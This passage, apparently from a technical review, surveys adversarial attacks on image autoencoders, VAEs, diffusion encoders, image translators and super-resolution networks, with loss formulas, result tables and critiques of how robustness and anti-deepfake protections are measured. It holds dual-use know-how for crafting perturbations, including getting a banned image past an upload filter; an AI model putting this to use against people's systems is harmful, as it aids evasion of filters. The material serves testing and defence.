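The attack works only if nobody checks the rebuilt image. If the decoder is deterministic, the sender can decode the vector before sending it and see exactly the image the receiver will get. This takes one extra decoder pass per image, and a tester should ask whether the system does it.

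### Three losses

Kos and colleagues mostly attacked a VAE-GAN. This is a VAE whose decoder learns from a discriminator instead of a pixel-by-pixel error, which makes the rebuilt pictures sharper. All three attacks look for a perturbed image $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|x^*-x\|_2+\mathcal{L}(x^*)$$

Here $x$ is the original source image, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the attacker is from the goal. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the perturbation smaller. Unlike PGD, this method sets no fixed limit on the perturbation's size, which depends instead on the balance between the two terms.

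In the classifier attack, the attacker freezes the autoencoder and trains a small classifier $f_{\text{class}}$ on its latent vectors. The loss is then the ordinary one for a targeted attack on a classifier, where $y_t$ is the target label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}=-\log f_{\text{class}}\big(y_t \mid f_{\text{enc}}(x^*)\big)$$

This lets the attacker reuse any known attack on classifiers, but it requires labelled examples of the target class and at least one other.

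The reconstruction-loss attack needs only a target image $x_t$. It uses the VAE's training loss, except that the reconstruction term compares the output for $x^*$ with the output for the target, $f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x_t))$, instead of with $x^*$ itself. The optimiser has to run the decoder at every step.

The latent attack skips the decoder and matches the two latent vectors directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}=\|f_{\text{enc}}(x_t)-f_{\text{enc}}(x^*)\|_2$$

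If the vectors match, the decoder must produce the same picture from both. The attacker can also target the average latent vector of several images, for instance to get a digit with a particular slant and line thickness when no single image has both.

### What the attacks achieved

The researchers tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces (CelebA). The table gives the mean L2 size of the perturbation, the time needed to make 1,000 perturbed images and, for SVHN, how many of 100 rebuilt images a person judged to be the target digit.

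| Attack | MNIST: size | MNIST: seconds | SVHN: size | SVHN: seconds | SVHN: convincing target digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 | No effective setting found |
| Reconstruction loss | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 | About 5 of 100 |
| Latent vector | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 | About 85 of 100 |

On MNIST, the latent attack succeeded with the smallest perturbations and took a third as long as the reconstruction-loss attack. On SVHN, it was far more successful, but its perturbations were also about 19% larger. The extra size probably explains only a small part of the gap between 5 and 85, but a fair test would have given both attacks the same perturbation budget.

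These perturbations are also larger than those in most classifier tests. On a 32×32 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, compared with 2.80 here. Kos and colleagues show twelve SVHN examples of the latent attack, and the generator rebuilt eleven of them as the target digit, a zero. But two of the twelve perturbed inputs already looked like zeros and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero, so a sender would have had reason to suspect those four.

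The order changed on CelebA, where the reconstruction-loss attack gave better likenesses of the target face than the latent attack, with a smaller mean perturbation (8.98 compared with 9.78). The researchers nevertheless write in the paper's summary that the latent attack "consistently gives the best results". Faces have no natural classes, so they judged the CelebA results by eye and gave no success rate.

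They also tested random noise as large as the perturbations from their single-step attack. It did not noticeably change the rebuilt digits, so the direction of a perturbation matters here, as it does for classifiers. A single FGSM step on the reconstruction loss also had little effect. Of 100 digits, none changed class when the plain VAE rebuilt them and only two did with the VAE-GAN, so a tester who relies on FGSM would wrongly conclude that these models are safe.

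### Scoring a rebuilt image

In the classifier attack, counting how often the classifier gives the attacker's label can overstate how often the rebuilt image looks like the target. The added classifier was 98.05% accurate on unperturbed MNIST digits. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 0% for nine of the ten target digits and to 1.98% for the other, and nearly all its errors were the label the attacker wanted. But many of the rebuilt images didn't look like the target. When the target was a 4, most looked like a 5.

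This happens because the classifier learned from the latent vectors of real digits. An attack can push the vector far from all of these, to a point where the classifier is confident but wrong and the decoder produces a smudge or another digit. The perturbation fools the classifier, but the receiver's system doesn't include the classifier.

Kos and colleagues therefore score what the decoder produces. They rebuild the perturbed image, feed the result through the encoder again and classify that second latent vector:

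$$\hat{x}^*=f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x^*)),\qquad \hat{y}=f_{\text{class}}(f_{\text{enc}}(\hat{x}^*))$$

One success rate is the share of images for which $\hat{y}$ differs from the true label. A stricter one is the share for which $\hat{y}$ is the target label. Both exclude images originally in the target class. On the stricter measure, the classifier attack scored 0% for the target 4 for every source digit, which agrees with what people saw.

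The loop makes errors of its own. In one MNIST run, the latent attack aimed at a single picture of an 8, and its strict success rate was 0% for every source digit. The looser rate was 100% for every source digit except 0, for which it was also 0%. We would expect this pattern if the autoencoder rebuilt that 8 as something the classifier classifies as a 0. When the target was the average latent vector of all the training 8s, the strict rate rose to between 12% and 100%, depending on the source digit. A tester should run each target image through the loop before using it.

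One of the published MNIST tables may be a copy of another. The success rates for the latent attack and the reconstruction-loss attack on the same target images agree to two decimals for all 90 pairs of digits. Kos and colleagues say they expected this because the targets are the same, but two different losses would rarely lead to identical counts. Their other runs of the reconstruction-loss attack also had high success rates, so both attacks probably do work on MNIST.

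Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) object in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* that the loop only works for labelled data and only checks the class. It would count any zero as a success, even if the attacker wanted one in a particular handwriting. Their own example is a contract that turns into a different contract on the way to the receiver, both of which would be labelled "document".

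They propose a measure that needs neither labels nor a threshold. The tester repeats the attack with many values of $\lambda$ and plots the distance between the output and the target against the size of the perturbation, scaling both axes so that 0 is the best possible value for the attacker and 1 is the worst. The area under the curve is near 0 if a small perturbation is enough to bring the output close to the target, and near 1 if only a large one is. In their set-up this takes 51 attacks per pair of images, but it avoids having to compare attacks of different sizes.

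### How the output follows the input

The area measure builds on an earlier experiment in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016). The experiment ran a latent attack on MNIST and SVHN with 100 values of $\lambda$ for each pair of images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the two latent distributions. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the rebuilt images. Larger perturbations brought the output closer to the target, roughly in proportion to their size, until the two latent vectors matched and further increases had no benefit.

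They then measured classifiers the same way. The probability of the wrong label jumped at a certain perturbation size, but the score used to compute it rose in proportion to the perturbation, as the autoencoder's output had done. The jump comes from the classifier's last step, which converts scores into probabilities. An autoencoder has no such step, so its output moves gradually toward the attacker's target as the perturbation grows.

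Tabacof and colleagues also tried to attack the output directly, but only blurred it. Kos and colleagues point out that this sounds like their own reconstruction-loss attack, which worked. Later measurements by Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that both groups could be right, because the better attack depends on the data and the model. The table gives the area measure multiplied by 100, and a lower number means a more successful attack.

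| Model and data | Attack on the latent vector | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional VAE, MNIST | 35 | 56 |
| Convolutional VAE, SVHN | 18 | 19 |
| Convolutional VAE, CelebA | 28 | 24 |
| Most resistant DRAW model, average of all three | 95 | 47 |

The latent attack was clearly better on MNIST, and the output attack was slightly better on CelebA, as Kos and colleagues also found. The two attacks performed almost equally on SVHN, so the gap of 85 to 5 may be specific to the VAE-GAN or to that experiment's settings.

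DRAW is a VAE that generates an image in several steps. The most resistant version used sixteen steps and looked almost immune to the latent attack, but the output attack halved its score. A tester who used only the latent attack because it is fast would have overstated the model's robustness.

### Larger VAEs and stronger regularisation

The early experiments used small models. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) attacked NVAE, a deep VAE that produced some of the best images of any VAE at the time. NVAE stores an image at many levels. The top levels hold broad features, such as the direction of a face, and the lower levels hold detail. They perturbed photographs of faces so that the encoder's distributions at the top levels matched those of a target face.

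They measured the results with a similarity score that compares image structure at several scales, where 1 means identical.

| Top levels attacked | Perturbed and original input | Their two rebuilt images | Rebuilt image and rebuilt target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

With one to four levels, the inputs stayed nearly identical while the rebuilt face took on the target's hairstyle, smile and direction. With eight levels, the rebuilt face was closer to the original than to the target, yet the encoder's distribution moved farthest, by 803 compared with 270 for one level. Part of this difference may come from adding up more levels. Either way, movement in the latent vector is a poor substitute for looking at the output. The experiment used only 45 pairs of faces.

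Kuzina and colleagues also tested a proposed defence, the β-VAE, which multiplies the Kullback–Leibler term of the training loss by a factor β. This forces the encoder's distributions closer together. Earlier work had found that a higher β makes a VAE more robust. On small pictures of clothing, attacks did move the encoder's output less as β rose, but the defence failed to protect the rebuilt images, which were still closer to the target than to the original. The model also described the data less well at high β.

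A defender might detect the perturbed faces with a score for how unusual an input is, computed from NVAE's own loss. The score was higher for these faces than for real ones at every level tested. But the attack was not designed to lower it. Before anyone relies on the score for detection, it should be tested against an adaptive attack that includes it in the loss.

### Large changes that leave the output alone

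An autoencoder can also fail in the opposite direction, when an input changes beyond recognition and the output stays the same. Sun, Chen and colleagues call this a Type I attack in *Type I Attack for Generative Models* (2020), and use "Type II" for the ordinary kind with a small perturbation. For a VAE they minimise

$$\|f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x))-x_{\text{ori}}\|-\lambda\,\|x-x_{\text{ori}}\|$$

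The first term keeps the rebuilt image close to the original $x_{\text{ori}}$, and the second rewards the attacker for moving the input away from $x_{\text{ori}}$. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the inputs moved by 0.611 on average (root mean square) and the rebuilt images by only 0.059. On SVHN the figures were 0.270 and 0.021. Both changes to the rebuilt images were smaller than the VAE's normal reconstruction errors, which were 0.099 on MNIST and 0.036 on SVHN.

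Many of these inputs look like noise to a person, but the decoder turns them into a clean digit. On CelebA, two face-recognition systems matched the rebuilt faces to the originals, although the inputs had moved by 0.308. An attacker could use this to get a banned picture past a filter that inspects only the uploaded image. To catch the picture, the filter would also have to inspect the decoder's output.

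A model that compresses its input can't entirely avoid this failure. The MNIST model of Kos and colleagues reduces 784 pixel values to 50 numbers, so many different inputs must share almost the same latent vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that defences against small perturbations won't help, because the two failures have different causes. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, because adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to changes in its input, and a model with this failure is already not sensitive enough. Comparing the input with the rebuilt image should catch both kinds of attack, since in both the output differs greatly from the input.

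### Attacks that stall

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that many robustness figures for autoencoders are too high because attacks stall when their gradients vanish. To compute a perturbation, an attack passes a gradient backwards from the output to the input, and every layer multiplies it by a matrix. The matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the gradient in different directions. Where a singular value is close to zero, that part of the gradient almost disappears, causing unintended gradient masking.

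Their attack, GRILL, measures how much the perturbation changes the signal after each layer. If $\delta_k$ is the change after layer $k$ and $\delta^*$ the change in the final output, the attack maximises

$$\delta^*\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\delta_k$$

The gradient has two parts by the product rule. One contains the gradient of $\delta^*$ and may vanish. The other contains the gradients of the early layers, scaled by $\delta^*$, and doesn't vanish as long as at least one of those layers still has a usable gradient. Adding up the layer changes without multiplying by $\delta^*$ gave weaker attacks.

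The researchers computed one perturbation for all images at once and measured how far it moved the output. On NVAE, which has near-zero singular values in many layers, GRILL distorted the output by 38% to 57% more than the best standard attack. On DiffAE, an autoencoder with a diffusion decoder, the gain was 14% to 16%. Two of the three models with better-conditioned layers showed little difference, as the explanation predicts. However, because running the NVAE and DiffAE decoders takes a lot of computation, the baseline for these models included only latent attacks and not attacks on the output, a choice that can affect the comparison considerably, as the DRAW results showed.

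The gap was wider with a defence that moves each latent vector towards more probable values before decoding. Both attacks took this defence into account, and GRILL caused up to 102% more distortion than the best standard attack on NVAE and up to 78% more on a β-VAE. The defence reduced the damage overall, but a tester using standard attacks would have overestimated the protection it gave. GRILL doesn't work directly on models whose latent code consists of entries from a fixed list, including some image tokenizers.

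### Encoders inside latent diffusion models

The most widely used image autoencoders are now parts of larger systems. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, removes noise from a latent vector instead of from an image and then decodes the result. It must encode a photograph before editing it. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) confirms that the autoencoders released by Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, were trained with both a GAN loss and a loss that compares images by their perceptual features. They therefore closely resemble the VAE-GAN that Kos and colleagues attacked. The discriminator is common but not essential, since the same paper builds smaller latent diffusion models around an ordinary β-VAE.

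Most recent research on perturbing these encoders aims to protect images. Artists and people who post photographs of themselves add a perturbation before publishing, so that anyone who tries to edit or imitate the picture with a diffusion model gets a bad result. In these papers, the "attacker" is the person using the diffusion model, and the perturbation is the defence.

The encoder is the obvious part to attack, and *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) calls it the more vulnerable component of the system. When the researchers ran PGD on the latent vector, without any gradient from the encoder, the attack on the remaining network became much weaker. The perturbation's effect grew in the middle layers of the denoising network and shrank towards the end.

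Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, found that perturbations aimed at the encoder fade too. The encoder outputs the mean and spread of the latent distribution. For five Stable Diffusion encoders, the researchers computed each output's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in the input. The constant was between 0.63 and 0.88 for the mean, so a perturbation shrinks in the mean, and between 3.9 and 12.8 for the spread.

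This seems to conflict with the claim that the encoder is the weak point. The reason may partly be that exact Lipschitz constants are very hard to compute for large networks, and an estimate can miss the worst directions, which an attacker looks for. The two findings can also both be true if the denoising network is even harder to disturb than the encoder. The model adds random noise to the latent vector after encoding, and it takes much less noise to hide a faint perturbation than to hide the picture.

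Qiu and colleagues compared 24 existing protections and found that the latent vectors of protected images stayed much closer to the original than to the intended decoy. Their method, VOID, instead enlarges the spread of the latent distribution, so that the model's random draw from it destroys the picture. It also perturbs the image to weaken the text prompt's influence on the result. They report that the imitations' average FID was 365 with VOID, compared with 113 with the best earlier protection. The imitations are therefore much worse overall, though a few could still resemble the victim. Decoding from the mean, as Kos and colleagues did, would also avoid the random draw that VOID exploits.

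Protections also depend on the model they were computed for. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (*Purify Once, Edit Freely*, 2026) tested six protections on 2,100 editing tasks. They passed each protected image through a diffusion transformer, a different kind of model from the one the protection targeted, and then edited the result. This lowered the FID of the edited images by 50% to 70% compared with editing the protected images directly. The transformer needed neither training on protected images nor knowledge of the protection.

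Zhao and colleagues point out that a perturbation that fails to transfer to another classifier is still in the image, but one that fails to transfer to a generative model that rebuilds the image may be missing from the output. Anyone can then edit this clean copy with any model, including the one the protection was made for. The researchers therefore test three situations: the model for which the perturbation was computed, a different model, and a cleaning step followed by either model. A perturbation that works only in the first situation stops protecting a photograph once someone uses other software.

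## Testing generators that transform one image into another

An image translator is supposed to change its input, so a tester can't simply compare input and output as with an autoencoder. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) instead compared a translator's output for a perturbed photograph with its output for the original. The goal was to protect people from unwanted editing by perturbing photographs so that face-editing software produces an obviously broken picture. An attacker trying to sabotage a translator would use the same method, so the results are also useful to testers.

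### Pushing the output away from normal

For a generator $G$ and a photograph $x$, Ruiz and colleagues look for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(G(x+\delta),\,G(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the squared difference averaged over all pixel values. In the paper, a disruption counts as successful when $L$ reaches 0.05, because StarGAN outputs with at least that error looked very distorted. The paper's formula gives the error as an ordinary distance, but the figures only make sense as a mean square. In one test the reported error is 0.017 and the average absolute difference is 0.090, but a root mean square can't be smaller than the average absolute difference.

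The experiments test four image-to-image GANs. StarGAN changes hair colour, apparent gender or age, and GANimation changes facial expressions. Pix2pixHD turns label maps into street scenes, and CycleGAN turns zebras into horses or photographs into Monet paintings. The table shows how many outputs each attack disrupted. I-FGSM is the same as PGD, except that it starts from the original image instead of a random point near it. Both attacks took 20 steps.

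| Translator | Budget ε | FGSM | I-FGSM | PGD | Mean squared error with I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.525 |
| pix2pixHD | 0.05 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.110 |
| CycleGAN, horses | 0.05 | 21% | 100% | 100% | 0.242 |
| CycleGAN, Monet | 0.05 | 22% | 100% | 100% | 0.802 |
| GANimation | 0.05 | 0% | 34.9% | 30.4% | 0.046 |
| GANimation | 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% | 83.7% | 0.098 |

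As with autoencoders, testing with FGSM alone would have been misleading. FGSM disrupted about a fifth of CycleGAN's outputs, while both many-step attacks disrupted all of them.

The attacker doesn't need the normal output as a reference. On StarGAN, pushing the output away from the input photograph worked almost as well as pushing it away from the normal output (an error of 1.444 compared with 1.574) and saved one run of the generator. Pushing it towards a black, white or random picture had much less effect, with errors between 0.335 and 0.694. Ruiz and colleagues also applied the latent attack of Kos and colleagues to each of StarGAN's internal layers. The largest error it produced was 0.817, compared with 1.365 for the attack on the output with the same number of steps.

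### How much a translator amplifies a change

The paper doesn't state its pixel scale, which is needed to compare the size of the perturbation with the size of the damage. A mean squared error above 1 is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the outputs must use a wider scale, most likely −1 to 1, which is common for GANs. If the inputs use that scale too, a budget of 0.05 is about 6 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

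A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, then gives the amplification. No input value changes by more than 0.05, so the mean square of the perturbation is at most 0.0025. For StarGAN,

$$\frac{1.525}{0.05^2}=\frac{1.525}{0.0025}=610$$

The squared error in the output is at least 610 times that of the input, so a typical pixel changes about 25 times as much. If the inputs ran from 0 to 1 instead, the same perturbation budget would be twice as large on the output's scale, and the ratio of squared errors would fall to about 150. Even GANimation, the most resistant of the four networks, enlarges the perturbation, with a ratio of about 18 under the first assumption.

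These ratios apply only to computed perturbations. Ruiz and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, so their results don't show how a grainy photograph would affect StarGAN's output.

### Why GANimation resists

GANimation's design offers one explanation. The network produces a picture $C$ with new colours and an attention mask $A$, which marks where those colours should replace the original. With mask values between 0 and 1, the output is

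$$G(x)=A\odot C+(1-A)\odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Wherever the mask is 0, the output simply copies the perturbed input, and the squared error there can't exceed 0.0025. Suppose the mask leaves 90% of the picture alone. The remaining 10% would then need an average error of about 0.48 for the whole picture to reach 0.05. The attack has to cause severe damage in a small area or make the mask spread.

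Ruiz and colleagues did not test this explanation, and part of the resistance came from stopping the attack early. In a later experiment with the same budget, increasing PGD from 20 steps to 80 raised the share of GANimation's outputs it disrupted from 30.4% to 68.7%. A tester should increase the number of steps until the success rate levels off before calling a model robust.

The threshold also makes GANimation look harder to disrupt than it is. In an experiment that appears to use the same network, an ordinary edit changed the photograph by a mean squared error of only 0.0215. An attack that stopped the edit completely would make the software return the photograph unchanged. The output would then differ from the normal one by 0.0215 and count as a failed disruption, although the person in the photograph would be fully protected. When the researchers tried to suppress the edit this way,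 the remaining difference between input and output was below 0.00005.

A large error can also leave the edit intact. In *LEAT* (2023), one attack on StyleCLIP, another face editor, caused a larger pixel error than a rival attack but did not stop the edit. Measuring only the region that the editor changes partly addresses this problem. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (Baek, Seo and colleagues, 2026) lists five papers that use a masked version of the success rate. A tester can also count separately how often the edit fails to appear and how often the picture is visibly broken.

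### When the requested edit is unknown

StarGAN and GANimation take two inputs, an image and the attribute to change. Someone who perturbs a photograph before publishing it can't know whether a stranger will ask for a smile or closed eyes. Ruiz and colleagues tried two ways to cover all the attributes. The iterative method cycles through the attributes, using a different one at each step. The joint method adds up the losses for all attributes at every step.

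| Perturbation computed for | Outputs disrupted | Remaining change when the aim is to stop the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A different attribute | 45.7% | 0.000309 |
| Each attribute in turn | 75.6% | 0.000080 |
| All attributes at once | 53.8% | 0.000017 |
| The requested attribute | 68.7% | 0.000047 |
| No perturbation | – | 0.0215 |

The iterative method did better than a perturbation made for the requested attribute. This is surprising because GANimation has 80 attributes and the attack took 80 steps, so each attribute got only one step. The paper doesn't explain the result, but changing the loss at every step may keep the search from settling on a weak solution. The iterative method also takes much less computation than the joint one, which needs 80 gradient computations for each step.

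Perturbations that stop the edit transfer between attributes far better than those that distort the picture. Even a perturbation made for a different attribute reduced the edit to about one seventieth of the normal change. This fits the attention-mask explanation, since an empty mask blocks every edit, whatever colours the network would have filled in.

### Perturbations that a translator makes itself

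CycleGAN learns from two unpaired collections of images, such as aerial photographs and maps. It trains one generator, $F$, to turn photographs into maps, and another, $G$, to turn maps into photographs. A discriminator for each collection checks that the results look realistic. To keep a map faithful to its photograph, training also includes a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises the difference between the photograph $x$ and its reconstruction $G(F(x))$.

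Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) noticed in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that the reconstructions were more accurate than the visible maps should allow. A pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the intermediate map showed the roof as plain grey. Many photographs match the same map, so the visible map can't determine such details. $F$ had encoded them in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal that $G$ used to rebuild the photograph.

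The researchers then added noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine detail.

An outsider can exploit this sensitivity. Chu and colleagues chose a target photograph $x^*$, started from an unrelated map and searched for a map $y$ that minimises $\|G(y)-x^*\|$. The result looked the same as the starting map, but $G$ turned it into the target. They note that the attacks on VAEs by Kos and colleagues and by Tabacof and colleagues, in contrast, needed visible changes to the input. They illustrate their own attack with two starting maps and give no success rate.

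The cycle-consistency loss, $\|G(F(x))-x\|$, has the same form as the attacker's loss, with $F$ supplying the perturbed map. Training therefore rewards $F$ for producing adversarial perturbations and $G$ for responding to them. Consistent with this, Chu and colleagues found that the perturbation needed to produce a target image shrank during training.

*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) introduces two measures of how much a model relies on a signal hidden in the translated image to reconstruct the original. The first replaces every colour in the translated image with the nearest colour from the map's official palette. This removes the hidden signal but keeps the visible map, so the rise in reconstruction error shows how much the model relied on the signal. The second adds Gaussian noise to the translated image and measures how much the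 reconstruction changes, combining the results for noise levels from 0 to 0.2.

They also proposed two defences. One adds noise to the translated image during training, before the second generator reconstructs the original:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|G(F(x)+\text{noise})-x\|_1$$

This disturbs the hidden signal, so the generators gain less from using it. The other adds a discriminator that receives the original and its reconstruction in random order and must identify the reconstruction. An ordinary discriminator never compares two images of the same scene, so it has difficulty finding a faint hidden signal. The table gives results for translating video-game frames into label maps and aerial photographs into street maps; lower numbers are better.

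| Model | Game frames: rise in error | Game frames: noise sensitivity | Aerial photographs: rise in error | Aerial photographs: noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 446.9 | 21.8 | 251.2 |
| With noise in training | 9.2 | 94.2 | 12.3 | 222.2 |
| With the extra discriminator | 11.4 | 212.6 | 7.5 | 235.4 |

Both defences greatly reduced the hidden signal. Their effect on noise sensitivity depended on the data. For example, training with noise lowered it by 79% on game frames but only 12% on aerial photographs. Neither defence harmed the translations, and the average accuracy of the label maps rose slightly, from 22.6% to 24.0% with noise and 23.7% with the extra discriminator. Making a classifier robust usually lowers its accuracy, but here the hidden signal had allowed the undefended network to satisfy its training loss without translating well. In one example, the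 undefended CycleGAN labelled a car as building and tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly.

A model can score low on the first measure simply because its reconstructions are already poor and can't get much worse when the signal disappears. MUNIT, another translator, scored only 2.5 on game frames, but it was more sensitive to noise than either defended CycleGAN, and its label maps were only 12.6% accurate. Bashkirova and colleagues tested only random noise. A defended model may still fail against a computed perturbation, so a tester should repeat Chu and colleagues' targeted search on it.

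The hidden signal matters even when no one attacks the translator, because some developers use its output to train other networks. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes a CycleGAN that turns masks into microscope images of cell nuclei, with a filter that removes fine detail from the generated images during training. Networks trained on the filtered version's images found nuclei more accurately on two public datasets. A tester can quickly check any cycle-consistent translator by saving its output as a JPEG, feeding it back and seeing whether the reconstruction gets much worse.

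### Protecting photographs from other people's software

Like the protections against latent diffusion models, a perturbation against face editors has to work on software that the person publishing the photograph doesn't know. That person has only one chance, while someone editing the picture can download it and try several programs, resize it or wait for a better model, checking the result each time. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues acknowledge in a later paper that existing methods may be too limited to be practical.

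Baek and colleagues tested seven protections on eight face generators. Some of these edit a single photograph, while the face swappers put the face from one photograph onto the person in another. Besides pixel error, the benchmark measures whether the output still looks like the protected person:

$$R=1-\frac{d(x,\,G(x))}{d(x,\,G(x+\delta))}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two faces according to a face-recognition network. A score of 0 means that the output looks no less like the person than it would without protection. A score of 0.5 means that the protection doubles the distance. The table compares PGD with the latent attack and with NullSwap, which targets the person's identity and needs no access to the generator.

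| Generator | PGD: pixel error | PGD: identity score | Latent attack: identity score | NullSwap: identity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN (GAN editor) | 1.3715 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| SimSwap (GAN face swapper) | 0.0440 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| BlendFace (GAN face swapper) | 0.0591 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| DiffSwap (diffusion face swapper) | 0.0046 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| DiffFace (diffusion face swapper) | 0.0069 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

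GANs and diffusion models are more fairly compared using face swappers alone, where PGD's pixel error is 6 to 13 times larger for the two GANs. Using StarGAN's error instead would make GANs look hundreds of times more vulnerable than diffusion models. This would exaggerate the difference because a face swapper takes only the identity from the protected photograph. The pose, lighting and background come from the other, unperturbed picture, so much of the output can't change.

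PGD barely protects against either diffusion face swapper, but the latent attack makes DiffFace's output about three times as far from the person as usual. According to Baek and colleagues, a diffusion model's repeated denoising weakens the pixel changes, but a false identity fed in at the start affects every step. They tested this by running PGD on DiffAE, the autoencoder with a diffusion decoder, with different numbers of denoising steps. The pixel error fell from 0.12 with 10 steps to 0.019 with 200. This supports their explanation, but a longer chain also makes useful gradients harder to compute, so part of the fall might come from a weaker attack.

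The benchmark confirms that pixel error alone is a poor measure of protection. On DiffAE, NullSwap caused an error of only 0.0053, far below the threshold of 0.05, but its identity score was 0.50. Errors for different generators may also be on different scales. PGD's error on StyleCLIP was 5.41, but the error between images with pixel values from −1 to 1 can't exceed 4. A tester should clip every output to the range a screen can show before measuring it.

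Protection against unknown generators is much weaker. PGD perturbations computed on DiffAE or SimSwap caused an error of about 0.05 on StarGAN, compared with 1.37 for those computed on StarGAN itself. The error on BlendFace was about 0.0001 instead of 0.059. The benchmark's transfer score, 0.44 for PGD on StarGAN, makes the protection look better because it averages several measures, including one for image quality that isn't zero for unprotected photographs.

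Computing a perturbation on several generators at once should help it transfer to unseen ones, as it does for classifiers, and Baek and colleagues report small gains from two such methods. However, the published results for the two methods on four unseen generators match to four decimal places in seven of eight cases. This suggests a copying error, so the exact transfer figures are uncertain.

### Compression, blur and resizing

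A protected photograph usually passes through other software before anyone edits it. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) saved 100 protected portraits as JPEGs at quality 75 and then halved their width and height. They measured the structural similarity between the generator's outputs for the protected and unprotected portraits, so a lower score means better protection.

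| Protection | Software it should stop | Similarity without processing | Similarity after JPEG and resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Forgery | StarGAN | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| DF-RAP | StarGAN | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| FaceShield | Diffusion-based editor | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| FaceLock | Diffusion-based editor | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Mist | Talking-portrait generator | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Silencer-I | Talking-portrait generator | 0.47 | 0.70 |

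DF-RAP is designed for the compression that social networks apply, and it resists JPEG alone fairly well, but JPEG followed by resizing nearly cancelled its effect. Tests that apply one kind of processing at a time can therefore overstate how long a protection lasts.

FaceLock is the exception, since its effect weakened only a little. Unlike the others, it uses a face-recognition model to make the edited face look less like the original person. The comparison doesn't include unprotected portraits that went through the same processing, so some of FaceLock's remaining effect might come from the smaller, compressed input. A tester could check this by adding that control.

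An editor can also remove perturbations deliberately. Sun, Lan and colleagues describe a method that shrinks and compresses the portrait, then restores the face and the background separately with existing super-resolution models. The method needs no training and uses much less computation than cleaning the picture with a diffusion model.

Some newer protections are designed to withstand processing. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (2025) shows a plain PGD perturbation that works until someone applies a box blur, which averages neighbouring pixels. The paper instead proposes using a second network to choose which kinds of processing to include when computing the perturbation. Some kinds still had to be included explicitly, because resistance to the others didn't carry over to them.

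*Phantom* (2026) adds its perturbation at low resolution, where resizing and compression do less damage. When images were compressed as JPEGs, blurred or resized, each at five strengths, the similarity between faces rose by at most 10%, and by less than 1% for resizing. This is the best evidence here that a protection can survive ordinary handling. But each test applied only one kind of processing, and DF-RAP also looked strong under that condition, so the next test should combine several kinds.

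### Enlarging small pictures

A super-resolution network enlarges a small picture and fills in the missing detail. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks* found that the best networks of its time were highly vulnerable to unnoticeable changes in the small picture. Later papers propose uses for such attacks. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*, suggest that image sellers could perturb their free previews so that nobody can turn them into high-quality copies. Malyshev, Molodetskikh and Vatolin (2026), in *Using Adversarial Attacks for Localized Generation of Super-Resolution Artifacts*, use FGSM to create faults in chosen parts of an image, which can help developers build fault detectors.

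Huang, Luo and colleagues attacked networks that can enlarge a picture by any factor. Attacking the output of such a network directly can take a lot of computation. Enlarging a picture 30 times in each direction, for example, produces 900 output pixels for every input pixel, and the attack would have to compute all of them at each step. Their method computes only a few random points in each small block of the image, so the amount of computation stays the same whatever the output size. Changing those points also disturbs the area around them. Attacking only the encoder's output was simpler but clearly weaker.

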